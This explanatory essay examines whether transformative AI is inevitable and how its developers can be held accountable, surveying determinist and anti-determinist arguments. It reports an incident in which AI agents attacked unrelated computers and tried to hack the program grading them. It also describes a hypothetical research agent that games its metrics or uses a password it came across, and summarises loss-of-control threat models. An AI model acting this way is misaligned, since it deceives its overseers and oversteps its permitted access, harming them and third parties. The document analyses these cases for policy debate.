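# Whether transformative AI is inevitable and how its developers can be held accountable

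## What "inevitable" and "accountable" mean here

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. A few companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders say it is nearly here. Some people think it will arrive whatever any one company or government decides. Others think companies and governments are choosing whether, when, and in what form it arrives.

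The disagreement matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose that in 2028 a company's AI agents shut down a hospital's computers while working on an unrelated task, and patients die. A rival would have released a very similar system three months later. Can the company be blamed for building the system at all, for building it that year, or for skipping a test? Who gets to blame it, a court, a regulator, the company's own board, or the patients' families? The answers depend on what people mean by "inevitable" and "accountable", and they use both words loosely.

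### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, has used "transformative AI" since 2016 to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later complained that most newcomers take the term to mean something much smaller because they have heard so often about a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale it meant, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the changes caused by the Black Death or the two world wars.

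This definition specifies the effect of AI and leaves its design open. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI could have such an effect without resembling a human mind, for instance as many separate services that together do most paid work. They also distinguish levels of transformation. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but left most of daily life as it was, while electricity changed nearly everything people do. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the long-run trends in wealth and health, and Open Philanthropy's term refers to change at that level. On their account, no group could reverse a transformation at any of these levels, even with the will, the knowledge and the money.

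Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make that measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They took a well-educated adult as the standard and scored AI on ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. Its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. They add that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. AI could therefore be transformative without being AGI, for example if a collection of systems remade the economy while failing the memory tests. A system with full marks would also change little if hardly anyone used it.

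Other researchers think human cognition is the wrong standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so it rejects the Hendrycks definition and favours definitions based on how fast a system learns new tasks.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at almost everything. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, explains why people confuse it with AGI. Breadth and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Yet many people who now say "AGI" mean something superhuman. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids both terms and writes about "powerful AI", which is much closer to superintelligence than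 to a well-educated adult. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay, describes it as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

These terms are so loosely defined that an announcement that AGI has arrived conveys little on its own. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang again announced AGI's arrival, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither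 man gave a definition or a test.

AI systems are very capable, whatever we call them. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the agent has to work out the goal. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on this test under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the set-up preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

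AI has also begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI development accelerated drastically in the summer of 2026, mostly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He also describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

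None of this is an industrial revolution yet. But Open Philanthropy points out that developments can make a transformation certain long before most people live through it, as may have been true of the industrial revolution by 1810. Calling AI transformative therefore doesn't imply that it is far off.

Frontier developers are the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Meta also train very large models. The best Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind.

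### Five claims inside "AI is inevitable"

A person who calls transformative AI inevitable may be making any of these claims, or all of them at once:

- It is physically possible.
- Someone will build it eventually.
- It will come soon, within years rather than generations.
- It will take its present form: general, autonomous systems that a few firms train at huge scale.
- Nothing could prevent it.

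Each needs its own evidence, and much of that evidence has little to do with computer science. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two scholars of government at Georgetown University, traces the dispute between people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it. It finds that they disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can reasonably predict, and how technology develops over the long run. Among the believers, it distinguishes a "strong" view, that the transformation is certain, from a "weak" view, that it is only likely. Its example of the weak view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and guarantees neither.

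Their example of the strong view is the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 declared a coming technological "singularity" inevitable. Vinge was surer of the result than of the process leading to it, which he considered unimportant and thought nobody could yet predict. His bold claim about the eventual outcome doesn't mention language models or data centres, so it doesn't support the idea that the systems now on sale were inevitable.

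Most statements are less clear-cut than Vinge's. Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. He adds that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy holds back, authoritarian countries will carry on. He concludes that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". The remark about the transistor concerns what happens eventually, and would be just as true if powerful AI arrived in 2090. The remarks about rivals concern whether it can be prevented, and they rest on a political judgment that too much money and military advantage are at stake and that there is no way to enforce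 a deal.

The same essay then recommends slowing the autocracies by a few years, by denying them chips and the machines that make chips, and using the time gained for more careful work at home. If that would work, policy partly determines when powerful AI arrives. In September Amodei went further and asked all frontier developers to improve their models more slowly, though explicitly not to halt, arguing that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He may well still believe that someone will build powerful AI, but he no longer writes as if no one could control the pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him. So did Musk, who added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Building a system and releasing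 it are separate decisions, so a claim that one is inevitable does not imply that the other is.

Someone can consistently accept that transformative AI is possible and that someone will eventually build it, while rejecting everything else on the list. For example, a member of parliament might think that brains are physical, that a machine could in principle do what they do, and that somebody will build one within two or three centuries. She could still deny that it must come soon, because the date depends on enormous investment and a supply of specialised chips, and governments can restrict both. She could deny that it must take its present form, because she would prefer specialised tools to general agents and knows of no law of nature that rules them out. She could also believe that it can be prevented in her lifetime, because she thinks the major powers could agree on a limit and check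 each other's compliance.

The member of parliament may be wrong on any of these points, and some grounds for her position are better than others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects the claims that transformative AI will arrive soon and in its present form, but his reason is technical. In an October 2025 lecture quoted by R&D World, he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators" and argued that the gains from making them bigger were already fading. The models of 2026 are evidence against that forecast. Her case is stronger if it rests on what governments could do rather than on the technology's limits.

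In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024), a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, makes a different argument against the inevitability claim. He treats it as the latest form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. His counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed permanent until American school districts began to ban it. The bans are good evidence that people can reverse a habit, but weaker evidence that they can prevent a technology, since the phones already existed and the districts were only deciding where children could use them.

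### Who answers, to whom, and for what

"Accountable" is similarly vague. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to make the term more precise. His subject was European Union institutions, but his definition also fits companies. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", a person or body with standing to judge. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Assessing whether a developer is accountable therefore means asking who answers, to whom, for what conduct, and with what possible consequences.

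Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named accountant stole from his clients, and the accountant loses business and sues the company that runs the chatbot. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) lists defamation among the harms in recent litigation, and OpenAI faced its first such suit in 2023. Hundreds of people worked on the product, a difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands, but the court avoids it by treating the company as a single actor. The company must answer to the court, which can demand documents and question witnesses, for the false statement and for the care it took to avoid such statements. Whether chatbots were inevitable is irrelevant to the case. If the company loses, the court can order it to pay damages.

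Even in this case, one part of accountability can fail. If the accountant were a public figure in the United States, he would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that risk, and probably nobody at the company knew the statement existed. Petrin, a professor of corporate governance, warns that rules requiring knowledge or intent leave such gaps. He expects real gaps to be rare, because a claimant can usually trace the harm to a corporate failure in design, testing, warning or supervision.

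Bovens does not require a forum to punish anyone, but it must be possible for the actor to suffer for a bad answer. Without that possibility, the actor is merely supplying information. A developer that publishes a long safety report which nobody can question is transparent but, on his definition, not yet accountable. Anthropic's promise of September 2026 is harder to classify. The company undertook to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the sort of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. This arrangement has an actor, a forum and conduct to examine, but the consequences are weak. Anthropic took on the duty voluntarily, and unless a government makes it compulsory, as Amodei wants for the other frontier developers, the main penalty for a bad report is embarrassment. The arrangement still narrowly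 meets Bovens's definition, because he accepts informal consequences and self-imposed duties.

Unlike a minister, who answers to a parliament, a company has no such forum by default, so someone has to supply one. People have tried four ways of doing this with AI developers. Under liability, a court makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened. Under regulation, a government sets requirements that a developer must meet before harm occurs, such as tests, disclosures or limits on what it may release. Company governance relies on the firm's own directors and officers, who have legal duties, and on the safety policies they adopt. Public pressure comes from voters, customers, employees and journalists, who can withdraw their support or damage a company's reputation.

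These do not all fit Bovens's definition equally well. He classes a rule set in advance as control, which becomes accountability only when the company has to justify its conduct under the rule to someone. He also doubts that interest groups and the general public always count as a forum, since they often cannot pass judgment or impose a penalty. Liability fits the definition best. Petrin argues that as courts decide what companies owe to the people their AI harms, they also shape the unsettled duties of the directors who are supposed to oversee it.

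## The case that it will be built whatever anyone decides

The fullest recent statement of the determinist case is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy and is hiring engineers to do it. They argue that AI developers only seem to have a choice between building agents that take over entire jobs and building tools that help people do the jobs they already have. In their view, agents are so much more useful than tools that somebody will build them, and a company can only decide whether to go first or wait for others.

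They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it decides now.

### From the telephone to full automation

Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, and often several people arrive at it at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton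 thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries needed explaining. For an AI example, Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model of that level first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and his co-founders find the same pattern in whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional armies. The co-founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They draw a parallel with biology, where octopuses and their relatives independently evolved an eye very like the human one.

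The founders answer the objection that people have refused some technologies by arguing that refusal is easy when a substitute exists. The United States could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They think the proper test is technologies that have no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many states built despite efforts to stop them. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to control strong encryption, and its efforts collapsed within five years. The founders admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but they think it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers quick and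 overwhelming economic or military gains.

They argue that AI fits that rule because a machine could in principle do any task. A country that refused it would soon fall far behind. Better tools for workers would not be a lasting alternative, because the worker would still limit output. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The same reasoning applies to nearly every job. The founders concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but they deny that anyone can forgo it.

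### Why competition would override choice

Allan Dafoe offers a more careful account of what pushes societies down the same path. He directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and previously studied technological determinism as an academic. He named his theory "military–economic adaptationism" in 2015 and explained it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

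Dafoe begins with a disagreement among scholars. Those who study technology up close, through engineers' arguments and abandoned prototypes, find people making choices and conclude that things could have gone otherwise. Others study change over centuries and find trends that nobody seems to have chosen, such as taller buildings, faster transport and more complex societies. Dafoe thinks each group can be right about the scale it studies. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon before anybody can say why. An expert on wind and ripples would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, but it still needs an explanation.

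His explanation is competition for wealth and military strength. A community can decline a useful technology until another group adopts it and gains an advantage. The community then has to copy that group or lose resources to it. This can happen without a war, because leaders who foresee the danger adopt the technology early, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel rather than by crashing planes. A firm or a country therefore has a choice in the short run, but over long periods and across many societies, choices that sacrifice wealth or military strength tend to disappear.

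Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns until the country had lost the skill, and Japan wanted little to do with outsiders for some two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. The government that emerged after about fifteen years of upheaval set out to learn every industrial art the West had. Japan had been able to give up guns and avoid outsiders only while stronger countries left it alone. The historian Thomas Hughes gives a gentler example. Britain kept a patchwork of local power systems, which Hughes thought suited its ideas of local democracy, until the Second World War made the extra cost too high and the country moved towards a national grid.

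This theory leaves more room for choice than the image of the stream in the valley does. The Japanese refusal, for example, lasted for generations. Dafoe also says that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, although he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments.

He has a separate argument about the timing of AI. Researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before computing power was cheap enough to make them very useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was likely to find the breakthroughs soon. He concludes that a breakthrough of this kind can't come much before computing power is cheap enough and is unlikely to come much later.

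### Superintelligence as the end of a trend

Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued for inevitability decades earlier, relying less on history and more on extrapolation. In 1983 Vinge did not explain the process. Fisher and Severini report that ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three causes: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines design still better ones, and people compete. He thought so much would depend on having superintelligent machines first that people would do anything to get them. This last cause is close to Dafoe's.

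Kurzweil tried to make the forecast independent of any particular technology. He argued that each technology improves exponentially for a while and then levels off, but a successor takes over and improves faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and he traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and projects it forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to fuse.

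It is a law only in the sense that a curve fits past data, and it gives no reason why the next successor must appear. Fisher and Severini recall an earlier attempt, the "Law of Acceleration" that the historian Henry Adams derived in 1904 from the doubling of coal output. Adams later predicted that progress would head straight to infinity by 2025 at the latest, but progress that year, though fast, was finite.

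Nick Bostrom's version is more modest and much harder to attack. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A world that stopped research for good would therefore not contradict him. He sets no date and predicts capabilities rather than designs.

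### Amodei's argument from politics

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argues against stopping AI this decade, citing competition from rivals, the lack of any way to enforce a halt, and the money at stake, which he puts at trillions of dollars a year.

He also draws on Anthropic's experience of lobbying for chip export controls and for what he considers judicious regulation, both of which American policymakers largely rejected. If even the simplest measures are hard to pass when so much money is at stake, he reasons, severe ones have little chance. The most he thought feasible at the time was "a slight moderation", achieved by denying chips to autocracies.

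The failure of mild proposals is real evidence, but governments often reject restrictions before a disaster and accept them afterwards. Amodei partly allows for this, since he thinks there is a decent chance that more concrete evidence of danger will one day justify much stronger action.

In his essay, he also holds other people's claims of inevitability to a stricter standard than his own. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He faults those who predict that AI will inevitably seek power for mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof. But his own claim that nobody can stop AI is also an argument about incentives, those of companies and states. He could fairly reply that companies and states, unlike future AI systems, have a long record, but then his claim depends on what that record shows.

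### Order, timing and form

The best historical support for determinism is the order in which inventions appear. The magazine Asterisk published an account of a project that maps the history of technology as a tree, with more than 1,550 inventions and 1,700 connections between them. Every invention descends from something earlier, so nobody could have trained a language model in 1930. But an invention's prerequisites don't determine how soon it comes. The hourglass needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of one is in an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks. People wanted to measure time long before then, since the Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago. The map's maker doesn't think the tree can predict the next big technology.

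Lists of simultaneous inventions don't show such delays, because they record only what people invented, not the centuries when something was feasible and nobody made it. The lists do show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had stopped working on the telephone in 1875, Gray would probably have introduced it. But Bell and Gray lived under the same patent law and hoped to sell to the same customers. The dispute about AI is largely over whether governments could change the incentives for everybody at once, and cases of simultaneous invention can't test that.

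Comparing separate societies is a better test, and the results are mixed. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to the Mechanize founders' essay section by section. The Cosmos Institute, which funds people building AI "for human flourishing", published it three weeks after theirs. Drago has a commercial interest too, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, a start-up that wants to give each person an AI model working only for them.

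Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations share. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. He also cites Roman concrete, whose recipe was a mystery for nearly two thousand years, and the state, which never arose independently in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas. These cases seriously weaken the claim that humanity develops the same things in the same order and the same way. They are weaker evidence against the claim that useful tools eventually spread, since wheeled vehicles are now common in Mexico too.

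It has them because the Spanish came. After 10,000 years apart, one civilisation had ocean-going ships and steel swords and the other did not. The conquest is therefore poor evidence for convergence but fairly good evidence for Dafoe's theory, even though the Spanish owed much of their victory to smallpox and local allies.

On timing, GPT-4 is one case, and the computing power it required depended partly on people's choices. The founders estimate the available computing power from Nvidia's revenue, which reflects what customers decided to buy. Drago lists other decisions that brought today's AI forward. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, donors funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit that promised no return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that these choices brought general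 intelligence decades closer. If Dafoe is right about cheap computing, "decades" is probably an overestimate. Dafoe's own example is a method of training models on human feedback, developed by researchers worried about safety. He suggests that without them it might have come two years later, when the market demanded it. A two-year delay is short in the history of technology, but it would matter to a legislature trying to pass a law before the next generation of models.

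The determinist case is weakest on what form AI will take. Drago remarks that although octopus eyes resemble human eyes, spiders have eight eyes and manage well enough. The cleaning example has a similar gap, because it gives a reason to expect machines that work without people, but not a reason for a robot that cleans rooms to also draft contracts. The founders' reasoning would still hold if thousands of narrow systems automated every job. General models have done very well so far and may stay cheaper than a separate system for every task, but subsidies and rules can change those costs.

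### Whether anything could count against it

Drago also argues that the thesis is unfalsifiable. A determinist can say that a society that did without the wheel for thousands of years got it eventually, and that a technology people left alone can't have had decisive advantages. Drago notes that the Mechanize founders narrow their claim from technologies in general to those with overwhelming advantages, and he suspects them of judging the advantage by whether people adopted the technology.

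Cloning shows why he has a point. The founders set it aside because its benefits would be slow. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, written by an AI researcher on the forum LessWrong, attacked their essay, and one reader there objected that cloning could supply millions of copies of the greatest mathematicians, surely an immense advantage. Neither side had said beforehand how large or quick an advantage must be.

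A determinist can answer by saying in advance when restraint will last. Dafoe's theory predicts that it will last where rivals are weak or distant, and give way where they are strong and close. Tokugawa Japan, protected by the sea, fits the prediction. It would count against the theory if historians found several governments that, under heavy competitive pressure, gave up a technology they knew to be valuable, went without it for generations and suffered no loss. The historians would have to judge the technology's value from what people knew at the time, not from what happened later. That is difficult and the results would be rough, but the theory could fail this test.

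The repair changes the claim, because a prediction about what happens under strong competition holds only while the competition lasts. Kulveit argues that humanity could become better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated at present, and another reader gave his side almost no chance of winning the race. That pessimism may be justified, but the determinist is now claiming that somebody will build transformative AI unless the main rivals agree not to and can hold each other to it. This is far more believable than the original claim, but it means the outcome depends on what the rivals decide.

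### From "someone, eventually" to "these firms, now"

Even if somebody will build transformative AI, it does not follow that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has to build it in 2027. People who think it does usually cite Amodei's point that rivals would soon replace any company that stopped. This is probably about right for a single company, because the leaders are so close together. But if five companies all withdrew, that could change a great deal, even if the withdrawal of any one of them would change little. Amodei also claims that authoritarian countries would carry on even then. But if the leaders stopped, Chinese developers might take longer to build it than their present lag suggests, because it is easier to build something after a competitor has shown that it works.

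"Eventually" can also mean a long time. Another of Kulveit's readers pointed out that China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had good reason to want it. Even a short delay may matter if people use it well. One reader compared this to stopping a car, which is safer for the passengers if the driver brakes gradually than if the car hits a wall.

Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible, so they need a separate reason for building full automation now. They think it would bring vast abundance and medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today, so every year of delay does harm. Replying to critics under Kulveit's post, Barnett added that he considers a violent takeover by AI unlikely and doubts that a pause would make it much less so. Even if a pause did help, he thinks the lives saved by going faster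 would justify the risk. This argument weighs benefits against risks, so a reader who estimates the risk differently can reject it and still agree with everything the founders write about aluminium and telephones.

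## The case that it can be refused, slowed or built differently

Many people who fear AI more than Barnett does also think governments can still decide what companies build. Some want governments to ban superintelligence. Others would let AI advance as tools under human control, or fund protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones.

### Prohibition

The best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Bloomberg reported it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In one sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public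 buy-in". In a preamble, they welcome AI tools, which they think could greatly improve health and prosperity.

In mid-2026 the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015, so one of the counts may be out of date. The range of signatories is more unusual than their number. The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser, right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope.

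Such different people could sign partly because the sentence leaves much open. Signers don't have to agree on who would judge the scientific consensus, or on the point in training at which a company starts "developing" superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says it only demands adequate safety measures and isn't a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Others do want a ban, and a bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would impose one.

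The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that claim, because the other 95% includes people who want light regulation or have no opinion.

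An earlier letter from the institute, in March 2023, asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who then founded his own AI company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign. He wrote in TIME that six months would be better than nothing but that the letter understated the danger.

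Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares set out their full case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the main steps. Nothing makes AI stop improving when it reaches human level. Engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so they can't inspect what a network is planning. The goals they try to instil in training may not be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. MIRI calls extinction the most likely outcome and asks for a moratorium that all countries enforce together.

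Critics have most reason to question the step about goals. A critic can accept that training is imprecise but expect developers to find and correct the errors in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky answered in 2023 that nobody can calculate in advance which threshold matters, so a laboratory might cross it without noticing. The incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers is evidence for both sides. The agents did something nobody had asked for, but OpenAI found out and the damage was small.

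David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, needs a weaker premise. His *AI is not inevitable* argues that the risk of people losing control of superhuman AI is large, though not certain to materialise, and not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. Uncertainty therefore counts in favour of stopping. He told The Indian Express that he wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". This would cover more than the Statement on Superintelligence does, because it would stop the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI even if that model were nowhere near superintelligent.

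### Money, talent and chips

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that human-level AI depends on scarce money, talent and chips, and that people can decide to withhold them. Frontier AI takes far more resources than the telephone, which Elisha Gray could have invented if Alexander Graham Bell hadn't, because it took only one inventor and a workshop.

Krueger makes the same point about chips, which companies get through concentrated supply chains. He wants governments to get rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them. On talent, Drago cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to one researcher, who turned it down. He reasons that firms don't bid that much in a field where capable people are plentiful.

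*“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (Lovely, 2026) calls the attempt to replace human labour the largest project in history. Lovely admits that the resources going into it are the best reason to think it will succeed. But he came to believe that stopping it was "eminently achievable", partly by studying the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's mind on arms control.

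Because talent and chips are scarce, a few governments could stop the work if they wanted to, but they may not want to, and the scarcity may not last. Talent will probably stop being a bottleneck first, since AI already does a growing share of AI research. Chips are harder to replace, but better methods tend to reduce the number needed to reach a given level of ability. Anyone who hopes to use these bottlenecks therefore has a reason to act soon.

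### Tools instead of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can have most of what they want from AI without AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) breaks AGI down into three properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without anyone directing or checking it. Generality is the range of tasks it can do and how well it adapts to new ones. Intelligence is how competently it does those tasks.

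He considers a system that is strong in one or two of these manageable. A chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it only plays chess. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and fairly intelligent, but a person has to act on the answers. He sees the danger in systems that are strong in all three, a combination that only humans had when he wrote in March 2025. Generality makes it hard to foresee what kind of thing a system will do, autonomy means that nobody checks before it acts, and intelligence makes it effective. The same combination makes people valuable at work, so a system with it could replace them entirely.

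The OpenAI incident fits this analysis well. The agents were general enough to identify that hacking the grading program might raise their score, capable enough to try it, and free to do so without asking permission. A chess program could not have done this because it can only choose chess moves.

Aguirre calls his alternative "tool AI". It includes narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It also includes general assistants about as capable as a competent person, provided that people are guaranteed to keep control of them. He would enforce this with caps on computing power and with strict liability for anyone who builds a system that combines all three properties.

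Suppose a company wants a drug for a rare kidney disease. A chemist uses one tool to predict the shape of a protein involved in the disease and another to rank 100,000 molecules by how well they might bind to it. She chooses forty, and her laboratory makes and tests them. If the ranking is poor, the company loses a few months.

The company could instead give an autonomous research agent a budget and ask it for a treatment. The agent would read the literature, choose the protein, write its own software, order compounds from outside laboratories and change the plan when results were poor. It might well find a drug years sooner. But if the company judges it by measurements on kidney cells, it might find a way to improve those measurements without helping patients. Nobody could list in advance everything else it might try, such as renting more computers than anyone intended or using a password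 it came across.

Laboratories limited to Tool AI would lose some of that speed and would still need scientists. They would keep the protein predictions, the ranking and much of the planning, because Aguirre's definition allows a general assistant to propose experiments for the chemist to approve.

The boundary is weakest in this middle arrangement. If the assistant proposes 500 experiments a night and the chemist can properly read only 30, she must either limit it or approve some experiments unread. Once she stops reading them all, the assistant is autonomous in practice, even though its software is the same and the change would go unnoticed under a cap on computing power. Narrow tools can also do harm, since someone could ask the ranking program for the most poisonous molecules. Aguirre accepts that tools carry risks, but he thinks societies can govern them as they govern other powerful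 technologies.

### Protective technologies first

Even if people eventually obtain every important capability, as Bostrom conjectures, they can obtain some sooner than others. Deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Luke Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defence tools.

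Drago's main precedent is renewable energy, which for a long time cost too much to compete with coal and oil. Governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for it anyway, manufacturers cut costs as they produced more, and it now competes on price. Drago wants AI to follow the same path. He would back narrow systems that outperform general ones in their own fields, cheap models that small groups can run on their own machines, and personal models of the kind his own company is developing.

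He admits that AI allows less time than climate change did. Decades passed between industrialisation and severe climate change, whereas AI could automate many jobs before the alternatives are ready. People who have lost their wages can't buy tools that would help them compete, so the market he is counting on could disappear. He compares this to nuclear power, which was once feasible but is now too expensive to compete with its rivals.

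The parallel with renewable energy is weaker in other ways too. A buyer who switches from coal power to wind power gets the same product with some loss of reliability, whereas a tool that helps a worker is a different product from an agent that replaces her. Cheap renewables also have not ended the burning of coal, though every tonne left in the ground still helps the climate. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, having many excellent tools would not make a world with even one superintelligence any safer.

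Progress on tools can also speed up the development of agents. Programming assistants began by suggesting the next line of code, and developers have since used much the same models to build agents that write whole programs. A subsidy for "helpful" AI could therefore fund the agents it was meant to forestall. Drago's approach looks most promising for technologies that are useful whatever AI turns out to do, such as software that is hard to hack. Unlike with prohibition, one country or foundation can start without anyone else's agreement.

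### What refusal would cost

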